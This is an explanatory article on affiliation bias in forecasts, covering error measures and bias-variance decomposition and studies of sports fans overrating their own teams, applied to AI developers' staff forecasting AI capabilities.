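# Bias in forecasts of AI capabilities made by people who work for AI developers

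## What affiliation bias in a forecast is, and how it can be measured

People often forecast the performance of something they belong to. Baseball fans project how well their own team's players will do next season, and employees of AI developers (companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic that build large AI models) forecast what their company's next model will be able to do. The fans' forecasts are easy to check. Allen's *Looking at the 2010 Fan Projections*, published by FanGraphs, compared projections for 206 players and found that fans of a player's own team rated him about half a win higher than other fans did. The second part of the article compared the projections with the season's results and found that own-team fans had overestimated players by about one win on average. Employees' forecasts are harder to check, partly because fewer are on record and partly because employees may have seen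 test results that no outsider has.

An affiliated forecaster is someone who supports, works for or takes money from the thing whose performance they are forecasting. Affiliation bias is the part of their average error that comes from the affiliation, rather than from bad luck or from habits that all forecasters share.

Here, optimism means forecasting higher performance or an earlier arrival than occurs, whether or not the forecaster welcomes the result. Psychologists usually use the word for overestimating the odds of good outcomes, as Love, Kopeć and Guest do in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, but that definition doesn't work for AI because people disagree about which outcomes are good. Suppose an employee dreads systems that outperform every human researcher, and expects them by 2028. If they arrive in 2033, her forecast was five years too optimistic.

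### Measuring the error

An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. (With dates the subtraction has to run the other way if a positive number is still to mean optimism.) Four summaries of a set of errors are in common use:

- The mean error is the plain average. Misses in opposite directions cancel, and what remains is the forecaster's lean, or bias.
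- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, whatever its direction.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors. One miss of 4 counts as much as sixteen misses of 1.
- The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which brings it back to the original units.

In an example with invented numbers, a fan projects wins above replacement (WAR) for five players. WAR estimates how many more games a team wins with a player than with a readily available substitute.

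| Player | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Error squared | Error minus mean error | That difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The mean error is 1, so this fan runs one win high. The MAE is 1.4 and the RMSE is √3, or about 1.7. The MSE of 3 splits exactly into the square of the mean error, which is 1, and the variance of the errors, which is 2. (The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, in the last column.)

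The split works for any set of forecasts. Write b for the mean error and d for the distance between a particular error and b. The squared error is then (b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d². Take the average over all the forecasts and the middle term vanishes, because the distances sum to zero. What remains is:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

MathWorld's *Mean Square Error* gives the same formula for statistical estimators. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Thought Economics, called the second term noise and described total error as "bias-squared plus noise-squared".

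Anyone who knows that the fan's projections run one win high on average can subtract one win from each, which lowers the MSE from 3 to 2. Subtracting a fixed amount can't reduce the remaining 2. Because a known bias is the easier part of an error to fix, it's worth knowing how large the bias of AI developers' staff is, if they have one.

An accuracy score alone does not show whether a forecaster is biased. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather-forecasting specialists, gives an example of ten temperature forecasts with a mean error of 0.8 °C and a mean squared error (MSE) of 10. The squared bias accounts for only 0.64 of the MSE, so an unbiased forecaster with the same scatter would still have scored 9.36. A biased forecast can also be more accurate than an unbiased one. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, monthly demand alternates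 between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias but is off by 1 every month, while a forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always too low but is off by only 0.5.

Bias is also a property of many forecasts rather than one, since a single miss may be bad luck. *Error measures* offers a rule of thumb for detecting it, which is to divide the running total of the errors by the MAE and suspect bias if the result keeps falling outside the range from −4 to 4. The invented fan scores 5 divided by 1.4, or about 3.6, so even an average error of a full win per player stays within the range after five players. Three or four famous predictions are therefore weak grounds for judging whether a particular AI executive is biased.

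Many forecasts about AI are probabilities of yes-or-no events, and the mean error works for them too. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% probability to each of ten milestones, four of which are reached, has a mean error of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

### One's own company, or AI as a whole

An employee of an AI developer can be too optimistic in two separate ways. She may overrate her own company's models relative to its rivals' models, which is own-team bias, or overrate how far AI in general will have advanced by some date, which is field-wide bias. An engineer has strong field-wide bias but no own-team bias if, for example, she believes that a competitor will be ahead next year and wrongly believes that both companies will have automated most office work by then.

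Evidence about own-team bias is weak evidence about field-wide bias, and vice versa. Sports data bear mostly on own-team bias, because fans forecast who will win. A fan can expect too many wins for her club without believing that the standard of play is rising. The AI data bear mostly on field-wide bias, because surveys and public predictions are usually about when AI systems will reach some level, and seldom about whose systems will get there first. The baseball ballots contain a little of each. Fans of other teams also forecast too high, by about half a win, so only the rest of the own-team fans' error can come from supporting the player's team.

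### Why affiliated forecasts might differ

Affiliated and unaffiliated people may give different forecasts for at least five reasons: desire, attention, selection, incentives and information. More than one can apply at once.

People tend to judge an outcome more likely because they want it, which psychologists call desirability bias. This is the obvious explanation for biased predictions in sport. The Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism* describes a study in which committed fans of American football teams in the National Football League (NFL) made predictions every week for 17 weeks. They were much more optimistic about their own team than about others. Desirability bias is a less straightforward explanation for forecasts by AI developers' employees, who may want different outcomes. An employee with shares in the company may want fast progress, while a colleague who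 fears fast progress wants the opposite, and wishful thinking would lead that colleague to forecast slower progress.

What forecasters pay attention to can bias them even if they don't wish for a particular outcome. Love and colleagues suggest that reporters who cover one team notice its new players and changes of approach, but fail to appreciate that the other teams have been changing too. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer sees her own company's improvements in detail but hears of a rival's only when the rival publishes them. That would produce own-team bias. The mechanism for field-wide bias has to be slightly different. She sees techniques working every day, but sees much less of the hospitals and law firms where a model must eventually be useful.

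People who already expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to take a job at an AI developer, so its staff might forecast faster progress than outsiders even if working there changed nobody's mind. A difference caused by this selection is not strictly affiliation bias, because the affiliation did not cause it. The staff's forecasts need not be wrong either, since some people may have joined because they correctly expected fast progress. The comparison group can also be unrepresentative. In FanGraphs' *Why Fans Do a Worse Job Projecting Their Favorite Team?*, a commenter asks whether people who bother to project many players on other teams are simply better forecasters than those who project only their own. Forecasts from the same people before and after they joined a developer would help separate selection from the effect of the job.

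Incentives affect what people say in public, which may differ from what they believe. The Joint Working Group credits Allan Murphy, a pioneer in the study of forecast quality, with the term "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. A chief executive has a reason to overstate the capabilities they expect when raising money, and may have a reason to understate them when a regulator is listening. If incentives cause most of the difference between insiders' and outsiders' public forecasts, that difference should shrink in a confidential survey.

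An employee's forecast may also reflect information that outsiders lack. She may forecast a high score for the next model because she has watched a half-trained version of it do well. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) treats information as a component of forecasting separate from bias and noise. FanGraphs found, for example, that baseball fans were better than others at forecasting how much their own team's players would play, but still rated those players' performance too high. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) sets out a sensible procedure for such cases, removing the bias before combining the forecasts, because discarding everything affiliated people say would waste what they know.

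### When a gap is a bias

Better information would make forecasters who work for AI developers more accurate than those who don't. A gap between the two groups' forecasts, however wide, therefore does not establish bias.

Suppose a developer's staff predict that its next models will average 80 on a set of tests, and outsiders predict 70. The gap between the two groups' mean errors will be 10 points whatever the models score, because the outcome cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. If the models score 70, the staff were 10 points too high and the outsiders were exactly right. If they score 80, the staff were right and the outsiders were 10 points too low. If they score 90, both groups were too low, the outsiders by twice as much. If they score 60, both were too high, the staff by 20 points, so the gap understates the staff's error.

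*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of this kind. Heads of leading AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the "rapid progress" scenario, which of the three scenarios offered comes closest to some of those claims. Panel members who work in industry differed little from the rest. Comparing these forecasts doesn't by itself show whether the executives expect too much progress or the experts too little.

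Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but in a closed contest a group's optimism can sometimes be detected sooner, because some totals cannot be exceeded. Every NFL game has at most one winner, so in a 16-game season the teams could average at most 8 wins. Before the 2014 season, the sports network ESPN assigned one expert to each of the 32 teams to forecast its record. Love and colleagues found that the forecasts averaged 8.93 wins, or about 30 more in total than the schedule allowed. The group was therefore demonstrably too optimistic before any game was played, and no inside information could have made all 32 forecasts right. Similarly, according to Baseball Prospectus, a podcast invited a well-informed guest for each of the 30 major-league baseball clubs, and the guests predicted 84 wins on average, where the schedule allows 81.

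The same test would work for own-team bias among AI developers. Suppose staff at five companies were asked for the chance that their own company will have the top-scoring model at the end of the year. If each group said 40%, the answers would sum to 200%, and barring ties they couldn't all be right. The test would show that the five groups' estimates were too high in total, but not which groups had overestimated. It wouldn't work for field-wide bias, because one company building a system that does a week of skilled work doesn't stop another from building one. Forecasts of AI progress in general can therefore only be checked against what later happens.

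Forecasts can add up to too high a total without any wishful thinking. FanGraphs' *Is It Bad to Have an Optimistic Forecast?* gives an example with ten baseball players, most of whom bat 500 to 700 times in a season while a few get hurt and bat far less. The injured players pull the mean down to 490, below the median of 575. Guessing 575 for everyone gives a smaller mean absolute error than guessing 490 (160 against 174), but the guesses add up to 5,750 when the true total is 4,900.

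Arrival dates for AI milestones are likely to be skewed too, since a milestone can be decades late but only a few years early. If someone gives an honest median of 2030 with a long tail of later dates, their forecast will be too early on average, and they would look like an optimist if judged by mean error in years. A fairer way to check median forecasts is to count how many milestones arrive before the forecast date and how many after. Over many milestones, the split should be about half and half.

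## Experiments and surveys on fans' predictions of their own team

The 17 weeks of football predictions in the previous section come from *Hope Over Experience*, a study by Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011). Before the 2008 NFL season, they invited 902 fans, spread fairly evenly over the 32 teams, and 728 answered at least one weekly survey. The analysis covers the 386 who answered at least 14 of the 17 surveys, a cut-off the researchers set in advance. Those who dropped out were much like those who stayed, except that they followed the league a little less closely.

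Each week the fans predicted the winner and the winning margin of every Sunday and Monday game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, so a fan with an average error of 10 points earned $1. The week's best forecaster also won a $50 gift card, and a website showed everyone's earnings each week. The fans therefore had some reason to be accurate, although the average fan earned only $10.25 over the season.

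Massey and colleagues found that fans picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, while those teams won 50% of their games. The share of picks for the favourite team dipped early in the season and then rose again, never falling below about 60% in any week. Fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

The share of winners that fans picked correctly in their favourite team's games rose by about 0.4 percentage points a week, while their picks in other games didn't improve. Accuracy can improve without any change in the bias. Suppose a team wins 8 of its 16 games, and a fan predicts 12 wins and 4 losses. If she places the four losses at random, she will get about 8 games right. If she has learned which opponents are too strong, and all four of her predicted losses happen, she will get 12 right. Either way, she has predicted four wins too many. The improvement is also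 less certain than the bias. When Massey and colleagues analysed the predicted margins instead of the predicted winners, they still found optimism but no improvement in accuracy.

### Desire or familiarity

A fan knows more about her own team than about others, and she may have chosen it because it was good. Either could lead her to pick it often, even if wanting it to win doesn't affect her predictions. To account for this, Massey and colleagues ran a regression with controls that included the bookmakers' point spread (the margin by which they expect a team to win), the team's record, its market odds of reaching the championship game, how much the fan said she knew about the team and how much of its games she had watched. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and the controls reduced this only to 16 points.

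Fans were also more likely to pick teams they merely liked, by about 4 points for each standard deviation of liking. Every week the researchers asked half the fans how badly they wanted their favourite team to win its next game, and the more they wanted a win, the more often they predicted one. The bias was largest in close games, where a hopeful fan has the most room to interpret the evidence in her team's favour.

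This is good evidence for desire as the explanation, but the fans rated how much they wanted a win after predicting the game, so some may have reported a stronger desire because they had just predicted a win. Self-rated knowledge and time spent watching are also crude measures of familiarity.

In games where the point spread implied an even chance, about 70% of fans picked their own team. Massey and colleagues conclude that an even chance looks like a 70% chance to people who want the outcome, but the figure is also compatible with a very small shift in what fans believe, because the fans named a winner rather than a probability. If every fan gave their own team a 51% chance, all of them would pick it.

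### Whether fans believe their predictions

A fan might pick her team out of loyalty without expecting it to win. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested this by raising the reward that fans would risk forgoing if they answered insincerely. In the second week of the 2010 season, 770 fans each predicted the winner of one game. About half supported one of the two teams, and the rest were neutral. The researchers randomly offered each fan either a $5 or a $50 gift certificate for a correct pick.

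With $5 at stake, 81.0% of supporters picked their own team, compared with 75.7% of those with $50 at stake. The difference was small enough to be chance. Bookmakers favoured the supporters' own team in 54.5% of cases, so unbiased supporters would have picked it about that often. The excess over that rate was only about a fifth smaller in the group offered ten times the reward.

Simmons and Massey separately analyzed 313 participants who seemed to believe their predictions. These participants gave their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, expected to be more surprised if it lost, rated their motivation to be accurate as high as possible, and said they genuinely believed their pick. They were still biased, though less so. Among all participants, the odds of picking the stronger team were 4.8 times as high for neutrals as for supporters of the weaker team, and 4.8 times as high for supporters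 of the stronger team as for neutrals. Among the 313, the factor was 3.3.

Most of the optimism therefore seems sincere, and a smaller part seems to be only loyalty. But the questions about belief came after the prediction, so some fans may have been justifying a pick they had already made. The $50 reward may also be too small to get an honest answer from a devoted fan. Massey and colleagues had pointed out that larger rewards wouldn't solve this problem, because some fans might then bet against their own team to make a defeat less disappointing.

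The finding doesn't apply directly to AI executives' public forecasts, because fans in the experiment could earn money only by predicting correctly.

### Forecasts that can't all be right

Massey and his co-authors judged fans' predictions against results or bookmakers. Love and colleagues surveyed fans and needed neither, because they could use the same limit that showed the ESPN reporters' optimism: teams can average at most 8 wins. The 32 teams play 16 games each, and every game involves two teams, so the whole league can have at most 32 × 16 / 2 = 256 wins.

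In April 2015, months before the season, Love and colleagues asked 1,116 American fans to name their favourite and least favourite teams and predict how many games each would win. They averaged the predictions for each team and then across the 32 teams, so that popular teams didn't count for more. Fans predicted an average of 9.59 wins for their favourite teams and 6.10 for their least favourite. Across the league, the forecasts for favourite teams add up to about 307 wins, 51 more than the number of games, and those for least favourite teams add up to about 195, 61 fewer than the number of games.

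The gap was wider among the 86% of fans who correctly answered a question about the rules, so ignorance of the sport doesn't explain it. The ESPN reporters' average of 8.93 was closer to 8 than the fans' average was, but their detailed knowledge helped them little in ranking the teams. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.62 with the results, compared with 0.59 for assuming that every team would repeat its previous season.

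Part of the fans' error had nothing to do with support. Good teams tend to slip back towards the average and bad teams tend to improve, but fans expected past results to persist more than they do. Over ten seasons, a team with 12 wins could expect about 9.3 the next year, and a team with 4 wins could expect about 6.7. The equation that Love and colleagues fitted to supporters' forecasts gives about 11.4 and 7.7, which is about two wins too high for the strong team and one too high for the weak one. People who disliked a team overestimated persistence almost as much. This mistake raises forecasts for strong teams and lowers them for weak ones, so it roughly cancels out over the whole league and can't explain why supporters predicted an average of 9.59 wins.

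The fixed total proves that the forecasts were too high, but not that desire was the cause. A person with only a mild interest in football might name a team as her favourite because she expects it to do well. Love and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their results, partly because many of the most popular teams were also among the most disliked. The New England Patriots topped both lists. This suggests that the participants were real fans, though a few could still have chosen their favourites this way.

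### Weaker effects in the laboratory

None of these studies randomly assigned people a team to root for, which makes it hard to tell whether desire causes optimism. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) cites a survey from the 1932 US presidential election, when 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Wishful thinking could explain those figures, but people may also know something about a candidate that makes them both like him and expect him to win, and some voters come to support whoever seems to be ahead. To rule out such explanations, an experimenter has to choose at random which outcome to give each person a reason to want.

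Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, ran seven experiments of this general type and found very little wishful thinking. In four of them, people looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours. They gave no higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two others, people read about contests, such as two firms bidding for a contract. Making one side more appealing had no effect on its estimated chance of winning, but promising readers a prize if it won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did gave much the same answers as those who would win if it didn't. The experimenters also offered a reward for accuracy, which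 may have limited any wishful thinking.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire can influence which evidence comes to mind, but doesn't change the probability people assign given that evidence. If they are right, an engineer who hopes for rapid progress might recall more of her successful experiments than failed ones, but would judge a fixed list of results as objectively as anyone else.

Krizan and Windschitl combined all the experiments they could find in which researchers varied which outcome people wanted and people had no control over it. How much people's wishes affected their predictions depended on the task.

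| What people forecast | Form of the answer | Samples | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Which outcome will happen | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | How likely an outcome is | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Contests and other realistic events | How likely an outcome is | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

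The odds ratio is the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it, divided by the odds that they predict it when they don't want it. If 50% of people predict a card when it would cost them money, a ratio of 2.26 means that 69% predict it when it would earn them money. The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and a g of 0.5 is medium. These values correspond to odds ratios of about 1.4 and 2.5.

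In games of chance, people's preferences therefore show a solid effect on their predictions but none on their probability estimates. For realistic events, the effect on probability estimates is small, and the average of 0.20 is probably a little too high, since two experiments that found no significant effect did not report enough detail to be included. Krizan and Windschitl found no experiments in which people with randomly assigned preferences predicted the winner of a realistic contest. That laboratory task would be the closest to what the football fans did, so the meta-analysis contradicts the fan studies less directly than it may seem to.

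### Guesses and probabilities

Most of the positive results came from one design, in which people predict which card someone will draw from a deck. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues repeated it with better controls in *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010). Fifteen students each saw 30 decks of ten cards. Each deck had two kinds of marking, and the students knew how many cards had each. Drawing a particular marking could win them $1, lose them $1 or make no difference, and they earned 25 cents for every correct prediction. The experimenter didn't know which cards a student wanted, so she couldn't hint at an answer. Students predicted the marking 68.7% of the time when it would win them money and 38.0% of the time when it would lose them money.

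The researchers then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. They paid some students if the true answer was the whale and charged others for the same answer, whatever the students predicted. The gap shrank to 5.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap was 26 points in a similar card experiment run alongside it. In a third experiment, they added questions that were almost impossible to answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. The gap for these questions was 17.5 points.

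Windschitl, Smith and colleagues explain the pattern as biased guessing. People assess the evidence fairly, but when it doesn't favor either outcome, they guess the one they hope for. Almost any prediction about a card draw feels like a guess, whereas most people know enough about the whale and the lion to lean one way, so they follow the evidence.

Biased guessing could explain some of what Massey and colleagues saw, because fans may pick their own team when they think a game is evenly matched. It is unlikely to explain all of it. About half the fans picked their team even when the point spread gave it only a 30% chance. In Simmons and Massey's experiment, fans of the weaker team gave their predicted winner about a 70% chance on average, which is higher than people would give if they thought they were guessing.

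Later experiments filled the gap that Krizan and Windschitl had found. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022) led students to favour a blue or a yellow team, then had them predict races between toy cars whose speed they could partly judge by appearance. Across six studies, not all of which used toy cars, participants predicted wins for their own side too often, especially when the evidence for the two sides was about equal. The researchers had also expected more bias on tracks with random bumps and obstacles, where a prediction should feel more like a guess. Their results as a whole did not support this, so biased guessing is at best an incomplete explanation.

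In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* (2023), Park, Windschitl and colleagues led people to prefer one side in a close basketball game or endurance race and showed them most of the contest. Some participants then predicted the winner, while others judged which side was more likely to win. People favoured their preferred side more when predicting, although the two questions logically have the same answer and each offered only two options. In one of the studies, the difference came from participants whose preferred contestant was the less likely winner. Park and colleagues argue that people seem to follow a hunch when asked for a prediction and turn to the evidence when asked about likelihood. They also mention petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that an exploratory well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below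 30%.

If forecasts about AI work the same way, an AI developer's staff should appear more optimistic in a survey when asked whether a system will reach some level of capability by 2028 than when asked for the probability that it will.

### What random assignment can and can't settle

When an experimenter assigns preferences at random, people who want one side to win know no more about it, on average, than people who want the other side, and they can't have chosen it because they expected it to do well. Any difference in their forecasts must then come from the assignment. A survey of real fans can't establish this, however many controls it includes, because fans differ from other people in ways that nobody has measured.

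Random assignment doesn't always isolate the effect of desire, however. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. These people thought the team more likely to win than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. The promised payment may have raised their estimates by making them want the team to win, but it could also have done so just by drawing their attention to the team. In an experiment described in Krizan and Windschitl's review, participants estimated the chance that a teammate would beat an opponent in 20 trivia categories, and stood to earn more if the teammate won. They were too optimistic about the easy categories and too pessimistic about the hard ones, whereas wanting the teammate to win should have made them optimistic about both. They seem to have focused on how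 well the teammate would do and forgotten that the opponent faced the same questions.

Experiments of this kind also create only weak desires. A student who stands to win a dollar, or who joined the blue team ten minutes ago, cares much less about the result than someone who has supported a club since childhood. Massey and colleagues make this fair objection to the laboratory results, since strong preferences may bias forecasts even if weak ones don't. Surveys of real fans are a better guide to how large the error becomes when people care a great deal.

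Researchers can't randomly assign people to work for an AI developer, so the evidence about AI staff will resemble the surveys of real fans. It can show how far staff forecasts miss, but will be much less useful for determining whether hope, attention or selection is responsible. Correcting a forecast mainly requires knowing the size of the bias, if the same bias can be expected next time.

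## Crowd projections of baseball players by fans and non-fans

Baseball is useful for measuring the size of the bias because fans of a player's own team and fans of other teams have forecast the same players on the same ballot. Before the 2010 season, the statistics website FanGraphs, which already published computer projections, asked its readers for theirs. According to FanGraphs' *The 2010 Fan Projections!*, readers first had to select the team they followed most closely, and the instructions told anyone who didn't follow a team to pick one anyway. Readers then used drop-down menus to forecast a player's season in ten categories, or eight for pitchers. *2011 Fan Projection Ballots Now Open!*, by the site's creator, David Appelman, puts the first year's total at more than 50,000 ballots.

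The ballots can be converted into wins above replacement (WAR). FanGraphs' *What is WAR?* gives the formula for position players, meaning everyone except pitchers:

WAR = (batting runs + base-running runs + fielding runs + adjustments for position and league + replacement runs) ÷ runs per win

The batting, base-running and fielding terms compare the player with an average one, and replacement runs shift the comparison to a substitute. Roughly ten runs make a win. An average full-time position player is worth about 2 WAR, and a candidate for most valuable player is worth 6 or more. WAR is approximate, and a player credited with 6 might have been worth anything from 5 to 7. A bias of half a win is therefore too small to see in one player, but it can show up in the average of 200 players.

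### Own-team fans against everyone else

Dave Allen's analysis for FanGraphs covers the 206 position players who had at least ten ballots from fans of their own team. Those fans rated the players half a win higher than other fans did, with about 3.5 runs of the difference coming from batting and 1.5 from fielding. Own-team fans gave the lower projection for only 34 of the 206 players, compared with the 103 expected from an even split.

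St. Louis Cardinals fans projected 4.6 WAR for Colby Rasmus and everyone else projected 3.1, which was the largest gap. The largest gap in the opposite direction was for Mark Teahen, to whom Chicago White Sox fans gave 0.5 WAR and other fans gave 1.8. Teahen changed teams during the voting, so some White Sox fans may have rated him while he was still an opponent.

After the season, Allen compared both sets of projections with the results, again for FanGraphs. The first four rows of the table are his figures. The last three rows, calculated from his rounded figures, split the mean squared error into squared bias and variance.

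| | Own-team fans | Other fans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, in wins | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute error, in wins | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean error, in wins | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Players who fell short of the projection | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Mean squared error | 4.41 | 3.24 | 1.17 |
| Squared bias | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the errors | 3.41 | 2.99 | 0.42 |

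Bias accounts for 0.75 of the 1.17 difference in squared error, or about two thirds. But the inputs are given to only one decimal place, and rounding alone means the share could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. Without their average bias, the two groups would have had RMSEs of about 1.8 and 1.7.

Bias explains a much smaller share of the total error than of the difference between the groups. It makes up about 23% of the own-team fans' squared error and 8% of the other fans'. The rest is scatter from injuries, slumps and unexpected seasons.

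### Better information, worse forecasts

In a further article for FanGraphs, Allen found that own-team fans projected too much batting value per plate appearance (turn at bat) and too much fielding value per game. He was checking a suggestion from several readers that these fans had gone wrong by expecting their players to stay healthy and play every day. Own-team fans forecast playing time slightly better than other fans did, with an RMSE of 186 plate appearances against 192. They also expected about 5 fewer plate appearances per player, so higher rates must account for all of the extra half a win.

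The advantage in playing time makes sense because regular followers of a team know who is competing for each position and who tends to get hurt. It wasn't yet obvious about 40 games into the season, when FanGraphs' *Do Fans Know More About Their Own Teams Than Other Teams?* looked at a few players on whom the groups disagreed. San Francisco Giants fans had forecast 131 games for Nate Schierholtz, and other fans 116. He had played in 37 of the first 39. But Chicago Cubs fans had forecast only 100 games for Mike Fontenot, and he was on pace for 126, almost exactly what other fans expected.

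The advantage was also worth very little. An average player produces about 2 WAR in a full season of roughly 600 plate appearances, so 6 plate appearances are worth about 0.02 wins, while the extra bias was half a win. Own-team fans did have inside knowledge, but it concerned a part of the forecast where greater accuracy made little difference. An employee of an AI developer could similarly know better than outsiders when the next model will be ready and still overrate how well it will work.

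### Objections to the comparison

The voters chose whether to take part and which players to project, so fans and non-fans may differ in more than their loyalties. One commenter suggested that people who project many other teams' players are simply better forecasters. This is a strong objection, because less careful forecasters might also be more optimistic about every player. Comparing each voter's forecasts for their own team with the same voter's forecasts for other teams would largely answer it, but Allen had only combined figures for each group.

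Because participants were told to pick a team even if they had no favorite, the ballot counted some people as fans of teams they had no attachment to. This would instead make the gap between fans and non-fans look smaller than it is.

The groups also differed in size, with an average of 27 own-team voters and 51 others per player. The larger group had an advantage because averaging over more people cancels more of their individual mistakes, but a rough calculation shows that this advantage was small. If voters' individual mistakes are independent and have variance v, the average of n voters has an error variance of v/n. For group size to explain the whole 0.42 difference in variance, v × (1/27 − 1/51) would have to equal 0.42, which makes v about 24. Voters' projections for the same player would then have a standard deviation of nearly five wins, roughly the difference between a reserve and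 a superstar. Group size can't explain the difference in bias, because adding more voters with the same bias doesn't change the bias of the average.

The check against outcomes covers a single season, and 2010 could have been an unlucky year for these players. If the projection errors were independent, luck would move the average over 206 players by only about 0.13 wins (one standard error), far less than the overprojection in either group. But errors for teammates may be correlated. One reader pointed out that the Seattle Mariners had many fans on the site and that almost the whole team had collapsed. In Allen's figures by team, which cover 169 players on 18 teams, fans projected their own team's players 0.92 wins too high on average. Excluding the 17 Mariners lowers this to 0.86.

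The analysis doesn't cover pitchers, only five of whom had ten ballots from their own fans. It also provides little evidence about unpopular clubs, and three teams had no player who qualified.

### Differences between teams

In the same figures, Baltimore Orioles fans overestimated their own players the most, by 1.8 wins per player, followed by Mariners fans at 1.5 and Atlanta Braves fans at 1.4. Fans of the Milwaukee Brewers and Toronto Blue Jays overestimated theirs by only 0.2 wins, and Cincinnati Reds fans underestimated theirs by 0.2.

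Luck could have produced all of these differences between teams. Individual misses had a standard deviation of about 1.8 wins. With nine or ten players per team, the team averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 even if every team's fans were equally biased. The actual averages have a standard deviation of about 0.5. They are therefore not evidence that Orioles fans were more biased than Reds fans, since the Orioles may have just had a worse year than their fans could have foreseen.

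Later studies compared fans' expectations with computer projections instead of results, which removes the luck of the season but introduces errors in the projections. Fox Sports' *Baltimore Orioles* found that Orioles fans were much more optimistic than the projections for 2017. However, the program PECOTA projected 74 wins while the bookmakers' line was 84.5, so PECOTA may have been the outlier. Tampa Bay Rays fans ranked 29th of 30 for optimism, although their team had a respectable projection of about 80 wins.

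### Stars and prospects

Fans don't raise every player's projection by the same amount. In the 2010 ballots, fans of a player's own team were most likely to project him lower than other fans did when he was below average. Matt Holliday was the only star they projected lower.

FanGraphs' *Comparing CHONE and FANS projections* shows a similar tilt among all voters together. CHONE was one of the computer systems, and the line that best fits the two sets of projections for 2010 is:

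fans' WAR = 0.17 + 1.08 × CHONE's WAR

For a player whom CHONE projected at 2 WAR, the line gives a fan projection of 2.33, a third of a win higher. For a 6-WAR player it gives 6.65, two thirds of a win higher. Fans probably don't allow enough for very good players' tendency to fall back towards the average, a mistake that American football fans also made. FanGraphs' *The Fans and Marcel in 2011* supports this explanation. It compared fan projections for the following season with those of Marcel, a deliberately simple system that averages three past seasons, moves the result towards the league average and adjusts for age. Fans expected better batting than Marcel did from good hitters and worse batting from poor ones. They also expected better batting from average hitters, so they had a general upward bias as well as underestimating how far players fall back towards the average.

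The excess in fans' projections was most striking for young players. Before the 2013 season, Dave Cameron's FanGraphs article *The Fans Versus The Algorithms* compared fans' projections for more than 300 hitters with those of a program called Steamer. Cameron said fans overproject total WAR by about 20% every year, so he first scaled their figures down to match Steamer's total. The table shows projected WAR per 600 plate appearances after this scaling.

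| Age | Players | Fans | Steamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and under | 45 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 25 to 28 | 118 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 29 to 33 | 122 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 34 and over | 40 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Fans' apparent pessimism about the oldest players is mostly a result of the scaling. Adding the 20% back puts their projections at about 2.5 for the oldest group, close to Steamer's 2.4, and about 3.6 for the youngest, a full win above Steamer's. All of the disagreement within the youngest group came from players aged 23 or under, and fans' projections were higher than Steamer's for 20 of those 25.

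Cameron thought Steamer was more accurate, but he was only comparing one forecast with another. One reader suggested that fans had probably been closer than the programs on recent young stars such as Mike Trout, and another called that cherry-picking. FanGraphs' *Projections vs. the Fans* reports that in 2015 the site's computer projections were closer than the fans for seven of the nine hitters on whom the two disagreed most, often because the fans had expected too much of prospects. Nine players is a very small sample, and picking the largest disagreements puts the more extreme forecaster at a disadvantage. A fan projection can be extreme because few people voted. Michael Taylor of the Washington Nationals, who topped the list of hitters, had ballots from just five fans in mid-March, according to FanGraphs' *The Fans Versus the Depth Charts*.

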